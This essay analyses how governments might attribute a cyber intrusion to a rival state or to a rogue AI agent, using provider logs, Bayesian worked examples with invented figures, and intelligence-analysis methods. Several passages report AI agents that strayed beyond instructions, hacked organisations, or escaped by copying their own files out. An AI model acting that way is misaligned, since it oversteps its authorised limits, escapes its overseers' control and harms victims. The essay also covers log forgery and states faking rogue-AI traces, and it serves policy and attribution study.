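Intelligence agencies can listen for signs that a rival did not order an intrusion. Suppose they hear the head of the rival's hacking unit asking colleagues whether the operation was one of theirs. If the question were sincere, it would be good evidence that the unit was not involved. But another service in the same country might still have done it in secret, and officials who suspect that someone is listening can stage a conversation.

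Hearing nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose an agency overhears something incriminating in 30% of the operations that a rival orders. It will hear nothing incriminating in the other 70%, or in any operation the rival didn't order, so hearing nothing favours the rival's innocence by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. An analyst who was 90% sure of the rival's guilt should still be about 86% sure afterwards. The 30% is invented, but the ratio stays small unless the agency usually overhears such operations.

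A developer's admission can be much stronger evidence, because a company has little to gain from falsely confessing to a break-in. Hugging Face could also check OpenAI's admission, because OpenAI's staff had found credentials that Hugging Face recognised. An admission is less convincing if it protects the company's government. A state caught spying could order a local AI company to take the blame, and the company might not be able to refuse.

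### When there are no records to ask for

Someone who runs an agent on their own computers with an open-weight model has no provider. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect them to remain hard to observe under any scheme. Investigators could still use decoys to recognise the model, but they would have to find the machine to learn who was running it.

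A developer's logs might show that an agent escaped by copying its own files out, with no employee or outside hacker involved. But the logs stop at the escape, so they couldn't rule out that somebody later found the agent and gave it new instructions. And if the developer was an intelligence service, the logs would be secret.

If an agent ran on a stolen account, even an accurate provider log would lead investigators to the wrong customer, such as a dentist's office whose access key somebody had copied. The instructions in the log could still show whether a person was directing the agent, but not who that person was. If the thief was itself an agent, the instructions might come from another model, and investigators would have to repeat the investigation for that model.

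A developer can also stay silent. It may not know what its agent did, as was the case with OpenAI for some days in July, or its lawyers may advise it not to confess to a crime. If the developer is in the victim's own country, the government there can demand its records. If it is in an allied country, the victim's government can probably get the ally's help, though perhaps not quickly. The victim's government can't force a company in a rival state to hand over its records.

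### When the rival holds the logs

Suppose a defence ministry traces an intruder to a data centre in the rival's capital, and a decoy identifies the model as one made by a company there. The ministry has good evidence that an AI did it. Only the company's logs could show whether anybody gave the order. The ministry's government asks about the intrusion, and the rival denies any involvement. It could say the same thing in very different circumstances:

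| What really happened | What the rival's government says | What it can hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Its spies sent the agent | "We did not do this" | Nothing, or logs with the order removed |
| The company's agent strayed, and the government knows | "We did not do this" | The real logs, if it is willing to |
| The company's agent strayed, and nobody has noticed | "We did not do this" | Nothing yet |
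| A foreign customer used the company's model | "We did not do this" | The customer's records, if the company kept them |

A government's denial is almost no evidence either way, because a guilty government would deny the intrusion as readily as an innocent one. An early denial can even make an innocent government look worse. If officials say on Monday that nothing came from their country, and a company there discovers on Friday that its AI agent was responsible, the officials' honest correction will look like a change of story.

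A government's refusal to share the logs is weak evidence of guilt. The logs might reveal how capable the company's best model is, how its safeguards fail and what other customers were doing. Most governments would hesitate to give that information to a rival, even to show they weren't involved.

If the rival handed over logs, the ministry could check many of the entries against its own records, which show when the intruder ran each command and which files it opened. Logs that matched, to the second, any details the ministry had kept secret would almost certainly come from the real intrusion. But the ministry has no record of the most important entry, the instruction that started the agent. A state that had ordered the operation could hand over otherwise genuine logs with that instruction changed from "enter the ministry's network" to "complete this training exercise".

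Outside inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the change, because they could compare the logs with the company's other records and question its engineers. METR's researchers did something similar at OpenAI, but they did not get data on all the relevant activity, even with the company's cooperation. A rival state would have to let foreigners examine one of its leading AI companies during a crisis. Companies could also prepare by regularly depositing a digital fingerprint of their logs with a neutral body. This would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would show if anyone had altered the logs later. The fingerprint would not help if the state had disguised the order from the beginning.

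An innocent rival's most convincing move would be to warn the ministry before it notices the intrusion. A government with undetected spies in the ministry's network would have a strong reason to stay silent. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was credible partly because the agency had no idea that anything had happened. But the rival would first have to know about the stray agent, which depends on its companies monitoring their agents and reporting what they find.

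### The planned channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel that could carry such a warning. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials from both countries had discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House wrote of a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words but referred to AI incidents.

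Neither sentence defines an incident or commits a government to hand over records. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a plan and said it would be for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

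Rival governments have no publicly known official channel for exchanging AI companies' logs. They can request evidence through ordinary police cooperation, but a government that is itself the suspect can delay or refuse. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an industry-led international exchange in which AI and cloud companies would pool signs of hostile agents. It could connect traces that no company would understand alone. The exchange would help with logs in a rival state only if that state's companies joined. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that privacy, antitrust and data-sovereignty laws could keep companies from sharing information.

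## Whether the anomalies would point to an AI or to a new rival capability

A government in a crisis may have to decide who broke into its defence ministry before any AI company has searched its own logs. Its investigators would then have to rely on the oddities of the intrusion, such as a mechanical pace, the lack of any demand and a strange choice of files. These might lead them to consider a rogue AI, or to conclude that the rival they already suspected had a new capability.

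### Why the oddities might reveal an AI

People identify a thing faster once they know it exists. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a 1968 article about how governments misread each other, the political scientist Robert Jervis cites an experiment with trick playing cards, such as a red spade. Viewers needed a long look to identify their first trick card correctly, but after that they identified others much more quickly. Jervis expected misreadings to be hardest to correct when the observer had no concept of the right answer.

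Investigators have had real examples of rogue AI intrusions since July 2026. Hugging Face had no such example when it was hacked, but it still recognised the intruder as an AI agent within about a week. The idea spread quickly. Nine days after OpenAI's admission, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that the central issue was when, not if, an agent would go rogue and hack somebody. It said the case differed from earlier automated attacks because apparently no malicious person had started it and nobody had directed the agent step by step. By late September, outside researchers were tracing further attacks to OpenAI's agents, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*.

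Intelligence agencies could start looking too. In March, Just Security warned that a state's hacking agent might become an unintended threat, and recommended that the United States make such agents an official priority for intelligence collection. That would help correct the agencies' habit of watching only the enemies they expect.

Investigators only need to think a rogue AI is likely enough to justify asking the main AI developers to search their records, even if another explanation seems more likely. The anomalies give them a reason to ask, and asking does very little harm compared with accusing the wrong country.

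### Why the rival might absorb them

Investigators have also learned that states and criminals run agents, and they have more examples of that. A public tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 289 published reports since 2023 of attacks in which the attackers used, or may have used, AI. The number of cases in which the AI carried out at least part of the attack itself rose from none of 27 in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. The tracker includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, so it can't show how common such attacks are, but investigators form their expectations from the same reports.

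Even full automation no longer suggests that nobody was in charge, since Russian-speaking hackers ran exploit_agent, as Otto reported.

The American cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending and disrupting networks, as quoted by Just Security. An official in Washington who had read it would naturally expect Beijing to be doing the same.

A new rival capability would explain the oddities well. The rival's use of AI agents would explain the pace, and its spying would explain the silence. The strange files might be a test or an immature system's mistake. Investigators could keep the suspect and motive they already had, and they would not have to tell ministers that an AI nobody controlled had happened to break in during a crisis. Most of the known rogue agents got into places like statistics portals, so an official could reasonably doubt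 that one had now entered a defence ministry.

On either view, the anomalies should increase suspicion of an AI, but whether they would increase it enough depends partly on how likely an AI seemed beforehand.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a starting suspicion with new evidence. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes experiments in which CIA analysts used it in this form:

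R = P × L

P is the odds of one explanation against another before the new evidence, R is the odds after it, and L is the evidence's likelihood ratio.

In Zlotnick's example, a foreign army moves troops to a border. An analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it isn't, so L is 2. If the analyst had put the odds of war at 1 to 4, they would now be 2 to 4, or 1 to 2. The troop movement makes war more likely than before, but still less likely than not.

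The analysts in the experiments judged only L for each item, and a machine did the multiplication. Zlotnick cites research suggesting that people are better at judging single items of evidence than at drawing conclusions from all the items together.

### A worked example

Suppose that a government discovers an intrusion and considers three explanations. Every number in this example is invented for illustration. Before looking at the clues, its analysts think there is a 60% chance that the rival did it, a 39% chance that criminals did, and a 1% chance that a rogue AI did. They then estimate how probable each clue would be under each explanation:

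| | Rival state | Criminals | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Chance of a machine's pace | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Chance of no demand | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of an odd target | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chance of all three clues | 0.0475 | 0.003 | 0.513 |
| Starting probability × chance of all three | 0.0285 | 0.0012 | 0.0051 |
| Final probability | 82% | 3% | 15% |

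The analysts multiply the chances of the three clues to get the chance of seeing all three. This is correct only if the clues are independent for a given culprit, meaning that one clue doesn't make another more or less likely.

The odds that the intrusions came from a rogue AI rather than the rival start at 1 to 60. The pace multiplies these odds by 1.9, the silence by 0.95 and the unusual target by 6, for a combined factor of about 10.8. The final odds are 10.8 to 60, or roughly 1 to 5.6.

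Suspicion of the AI has risen fifteenfold, from 1% to 15%. Yet the analysts now blame the rival more than before, at 82% instead of 60%. The reason is clear if they take the clues one at a time:

| After | Rival state | Criminals | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's pace | 70% | 27% | 2% |
| No demand | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Odd target | 82% | 3% | 15% |

The silence nearly rules out the criminals, and almost all of their share of the probability shifts to the rival. The odd target then makes the rival less likely, but not enough to cancel that increase.

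In a crisis, the analysts might start by putting the probability that the rival was responsible at 90%, with 9.5% for criminals and 0.5% for a rogue AI. After seeing the same clues, they would put the rival at about 94% and the AI at about 6%. They would be more certain of the rival's guilt only because they had started out more certain.

Suppose that, in the first case, an AI company finds a log from one of its test agents that matches the intrusion. The analysts think such a log would turn up half the time if a rogue AI was responsible, and once in a thousand times if anyone else was. The probability that a rogue AI was responsible then rises from 15% to about 99%.

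### Which numbers matter most

Changing one input at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Change to the first example | Rival state | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 15% |
| Rogue AI starts at 5% and criminals at 35% | 52% | 46% |
| Target is not odd, so the analysts leave that clue out | 93% | 3% |
| A rival would pick such a target only 1 time in 100 | 31% | 56% |
| The rival's intrusions run at a machine's pace as often as an AI's | 90% | 8% |
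| A matching provider log turns up | 1% | 99% |
| Every provider searches and finds no log | 88% | 8% |

The probability that analysts assign to a rogue AI before weighing the clues has a large effect on their conclusion, and it is the number they know least about. They can't get it from a list of known incidents, because the list omits any AI intrusions that were wrongly blamed on a state. Two analysts who start at 5% and 1% could agree about every clue and still disagree about whether to accuse the rival.

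Of the three original clues, only the choice of target does much to distinguish an AI from the rival. A defence ministry is a normal target for a foreign intelligence service, so that clue may be missing in the case that matters most. The probability that the intruder is an AI is then only 3%, unless the choice of stolen files was odd enough to make up for the ordinary target.

The pace is likely to become a weaker clue. AI carries out a rising share of reported attacks, which suggests that the rival's 0.5 will move closer to the AI's 0.95. In this example, the silence raises suspicion of the rival more than any other clue.

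The provider's log is by far the strongest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 500. If the companies search and find nothing, the analysts should become somewhat more suspicious of the rival. They could easily become too suspicious, because agents on open-weight models leave no such log. The more common those agents are, the less an empty search should raise the analysts' suspicion.

### How a "new capability" can explain anything

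The example assumes that the clues are independent, but Zlotnick found that this assumption often fails in a particular way. Suppose a large country threatens a small neighbour, puts its forces on alert, and then moves troops towards the border. An analyst who doubts that it will invade might expect either strong pressure without an invasion or not much action at all. By the time the troops move, the threats and alerts have already made the second view untenable. Troop movements fit strong pressure about as well as they fit an invasion, so the analyst learns almost nothing from them, even though they will later look like an obvious warning.

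The same thing can happen to the suspicion of a rival. Suppose the analysts split their 60% into 50% for an ordinary operation and 10% for a trial of a new system of autonomous agents. The trial would always run at a machine's pace, and they think it would hit an odd target 40% of the time, because an untested system makes mistakes. An ordinary operation would run at a machine's pace 40% of the time and hit an odd target 4% of the time. Averaged over the whole 60%, the chance of a machine's pace is 0.5 and the chance of an odd target is 0.1, the same as in the first example.

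But the rival now ends at 88% and the rogue AI at 10%. The trial alone accounts for 73%. The mechanical pace makes the analysts think of a new system, so the odd target surprises them less. Their calculation is correct given their assumptions, because a rival's new capability would be a good explanation if such trials were that common.

Analysts could think of the trial only after seeing the odd target, and then forget that it started with a probability of just 10%. If they treat the whole 60% as though it had always meant a trial, they will put the rival at 97% and the AI at 2%. They can avoid this mistake by writing down what they expect from the rival before they examine the stolen files.

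### Solar Sunrise

American officials faced a real case of this kind in February 1998. They were preparing for possible military action against Iraq, which had restricted UN weapons inspectors, when somebody began breaking into unclassified military computers. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2023), the intruders compromised at least 11 Defense Department systems. The military also found intruders in its logistics, administration and accounting systems, which it needed to send forces abroad.

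Investigators traced part of the activity to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The FBI memo *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (18 February 1998) reported that the scale and timing of the activity had raised major concerns at the Defense Department. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

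After three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenebaum, who had been guiding them.

Accounts differ on how firmly officials believed Iraq was responsible. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that the Defense Department's investigation at first attributed the attacks to Iraq, and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. But in DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, Hamre recalled that after about a week officials became convinced the intruders were probably hackers. The overseas link kept them from being sure.

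In Hamre's more encouraging version, officials in a crisis doubted the obvious suspect fairly soon, probably because they already knew that young people broke into computers for fun. That supports the view that familiarity with rogue AIs would help. But in both versions, a foreign network address and bad timing were enough to make officials suspect an enemy state, even though nobody had planted a clue to frame it. The FBI could also search the teenagers' homes in California, whereas it would have had a harder time investigating an agent running on rented machines abroad.

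Defenders have also mistaken a test for a rival's attack. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. As Baliga and colleagues recount, the Michigan Democratic Party had hired people to simulate a Russian intrusion. The case closely resembles that of a stray test agent, except that the people who ordered this test were able to clear up the mistake.

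### Why analysts look for a plan

Jervis suggests that governments see each other as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. Officials know about the arguments and mistakes behind their own policies, but they see only the results of a rival's, so they construct a rational explanation. He adds that a government that suffers harm tends to believe the other side intended it. A ministry that found two rogue agents in its network would probably see them as one operation with a purpose.

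Jervis also thinks leaders more often overestimate a rival's hostility than underestimate it. Some parts of a government consider it their job to be suspicious, and officials often feel it is safer to assume the worst.

*Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), which the CIA published for its analysts, also warns that people expect large effects to have large causes. This is one reason many refuse to believe that Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy alone. An AI agent looking for a file for a report on old helicopters would seem far too small a cause for the breach of a defence ministry during a crisis.

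People also see plans where there are none. During the Second World War, Londoners had theories about where German bombs fell and used them to decide where to live. A later analysis found that the clusters of hits were close to random. Investigators who mapped a stray agent's victims might just as easily see a strategy in the pattern.

This is weaker evidence than it may look, because Jervis illustrates his hypotheses with historical cases but doesn't test them. The CIA's text says that most intelligence analysts are not especially prone to conspiracy theories, even though they see more real conspiracies than other people do. Jervis also points out that overestimating a rival's hostility can be prudent if trusting a hostile state would do more harm.

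The most relevant mistake here is to count evidence as support for one explanation when it fits others equally well. Jervis gives an example from 1940, when the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' initial course as confirmation. Ships invading Norway would have taken the same course, and the invasion followed. A mechanical pace and a missing demand are ambiguous in the same way, because a rival's agent and a rogue AI would both produce them.

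### Testing the explanations against each other

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that began as articles for CIA analysts, offers a procedure for avoiding this mistake. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* says that most analysts pick the answer they suspect and check whether the evidence supports it. If it does, they stop. Heuer wants them to list all the reasonable explanations first and then compare each piece of evidence with every one of them:

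| Evidence | Rival state | Criminals | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's pace | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No demand | Fits | Fits badly | Fits |
| Odd target | Fits badly | Fits badly | Fits |

The analysts then delete evidence that fits every explanation. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. Next they try to disprove each explanation, because it is easy to compile a long list of supporting evidence for almost any theory. They check whether their conclusion depends on one or two pieces of evidence that could be wrong. Finally, they report how likely each explanation is and name future events that would change their minds. For the ministry, one such event might be finding the same intruder in the rival's own companies.

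The most useful part for the rogue AI case is Heuer's distinction between an explanation analysts have disproved and one they have no evidence for. If they drop the second kind early, they will never look for the evidence. A ministry that applied this distinction would keep a rogue AI on its list of possible explanations even before it had any evidence for one, and might therefore ask the AI companies about their logs.

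The procedure is less reliable for deciding which explanation is most likely. Heuer suggests a rough first ranking in which the explanation with the least evidence against it is probably the best. In the table above, that is the rogue AI, which the Bayesian calculation gave a probability of only 15%. The two methods disagree because the table leaves out how rare such intrusions are. Heuer tells analysts to include their own assumptions as evidence, so they could add a row for the rarity of rogue AIs in defence ministries, and would then have to argue openly about how rare they are.

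### Blame for where the AI was built or hosted

The investigators might find that the agent ran on servers in the rival's territory, or on a model made by one of its companies. That would be evidence against the rival, but weaker than it seems. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of intrusions by the rival's spies would involve a model from their own country, and that 40% of intrusions by criminals or rogue AIs would also involve one, because the country's free models are popular. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, so adding this clue to the first example would raise the probability that the rival was responsible from 82% to 90%.

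The location of an intruder's servers has misled people before, or at least left them unsure who was responsible. In 2009, researchers traced GhostNet, a spying operation against governments and companies around the world, to China. According to Baliga and colleagues, the researchers thought the culprit could be the Chinese government or another state working from inside China to mislead observers. A country with a reputation for hacking attracts intruders who want to hide behind that reputation. A rogue AI that rented cheap servers there would get the same cover without seeking it.

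Even a correct finding could lead to the wrong accusation. Suppose the ministry establishes that a company in the rival state lost control of its agent. If officials announce that an AI from that country broke into the ministry, many people could conclude that the country's government was responsible. Jervis describes a similar confusion in the late 1880s, when the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa. Their representatives on the islands behaved provocatively, and each government tended to assume that its own people were obeying instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions could cause the same confusion, particularly if the rival's government is also slow to believe that the agent came from one of its own companies.

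Some people would hold the country responsible anyway. Richard Werner of Trend Micro, writing about the Hugging Face intrusion in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, accepts that the AI acted on its own but calls this irrelevant to who is responsible. He argues that an organisation must answer for its decisions to build such a system, loosen its safeguards andIeave it inadequately contained. This is a convincing argument about the company, but it doesn't follow that the company's government should answer in the same way, since it may have known nothing about the test.

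State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* notes that NATO and the United Nations have no doctrine for dividing responsibility among a state, the people operating an AI and the company that provides it. The article addresses state-directed campaigns like GTG-1002. Responsibility is harder to divide when the intruder is a stray agent, because the state gave no order and the operators meant no harm.

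### "Our AI went rogue"

A guilty state could exploit this by saying that its agent had acted without orders. States have already hidden behind people with no official role. After the 2016 breach of the Democratic National Committee, many people first blamed Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented him to hide their involvement.

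Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model that helps explain when such excuses work. It has several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees an imperfect signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, and decides whether to punish anyone. It gains from punishing the guilty attacker and loses from punishing an innocent one, so it acts only when it is sure enough. Leaving out false alarms, the probability that attacker *i* is guilty is:

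βᵢ = pᵢπᵢ / (p₁π₁ + p₂π₂ + … + pₙπₙ)

Here pᵢ is how likely attacker *i* is to strike when it has the opportunity, and πᵢ is how likely the signal would be if it did. This is Bayes' rule again, but in this model the attackers also know how the defender reasons. If one of them becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less after the same evidence, so they have less to fear and attack more too. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky gives the example that if the United States always blames Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity.

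The model contains no AI, but a rogue AI can be added to it as an attacker that threats don't deter. Suppose the government in the first example acts only when it is at least 75% sure who attacked. It is 82% sure that the rival did, so it would act. If rogue AIs became more common and the starting probability that one was behind the attack rose to 5%, the same clues would make the government only 52% sure it was the rival, and it would hold back. A rival that understood this would have less reason to restrain its own hackers. Conversely, when a rival is very aggressive, investigators are less likely to suspect a rogue AI that breaks in.

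The model also predicts that an attacker will, other things being equal, imitate a culprit that is active and easy to detect, identify and copy. The stray agents of 2026 fit that description fairly well, because they were noisy and researchers have published their habits in detail. A state could tell its agents to copy those habits. Faking a rogue AI's traces therefore becomes more useful to a state as investigators get better at recognising such an AI.

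However, copying the traces would hinder a state's own intrusion. An agent that fills the victim's logs with nonsense is more likely to get caught, and one sent to odd places wastes time there. A state that openly claims its AI went rogue also admits that the agent was its own. This admission would hurt a state that nobody suspected, so the excuse is most useful after the victim has traced the intrusion. A warning that comes before anyone has noticed the intrusion is therefore easier to believe.

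They would also have to ask whether any log that came with the excuse was genuine. In the worked example, the log was nearly conclusive because a guilty rival could produce one only 0.1% of the time. If the rival controlled the company and could produce a convincing forgery 5% of the time, the same log would put the probability that a rogue AI was responsible at 64% instead of 99%. Starting from the crisis probabilities, that figure would reach only 37%, and the rival would still be the more likely culprit. Zlotnick warns that analysts' trust in a source depends on what they already believe. In 1962, some found it hard to believe Cuban refugees' reports of missiles because they thought Moscow would not be so foolish. Analysts who are sure of the rival's guilt would probably call even a genuine log a forgery.

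Waiting for perfect proof can make attacks more likely. In one of the model's examples, the United States learns to recognise code that only North Korea uses, but the code appears in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When it is missing, American officials become less willing to blame North Korea on the evidence of its servers alone, so North Korea's probability of attacking rises from a quarter to a third. Similarly, if a ministry came to expect to intercept an order whenever a rival was guilty, a rival that kept its orders off the telephone could more easily claim that its AI had gone rogue.

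A government could make the excuse that an AI agent went rogue worthless by treating a state the same way whether the state sent the agent or one of its companies lost control of it. But an innocent state would then gain nothing by admitting the loss of control, and without that admission the victim might never learn that nobody sent the agent.
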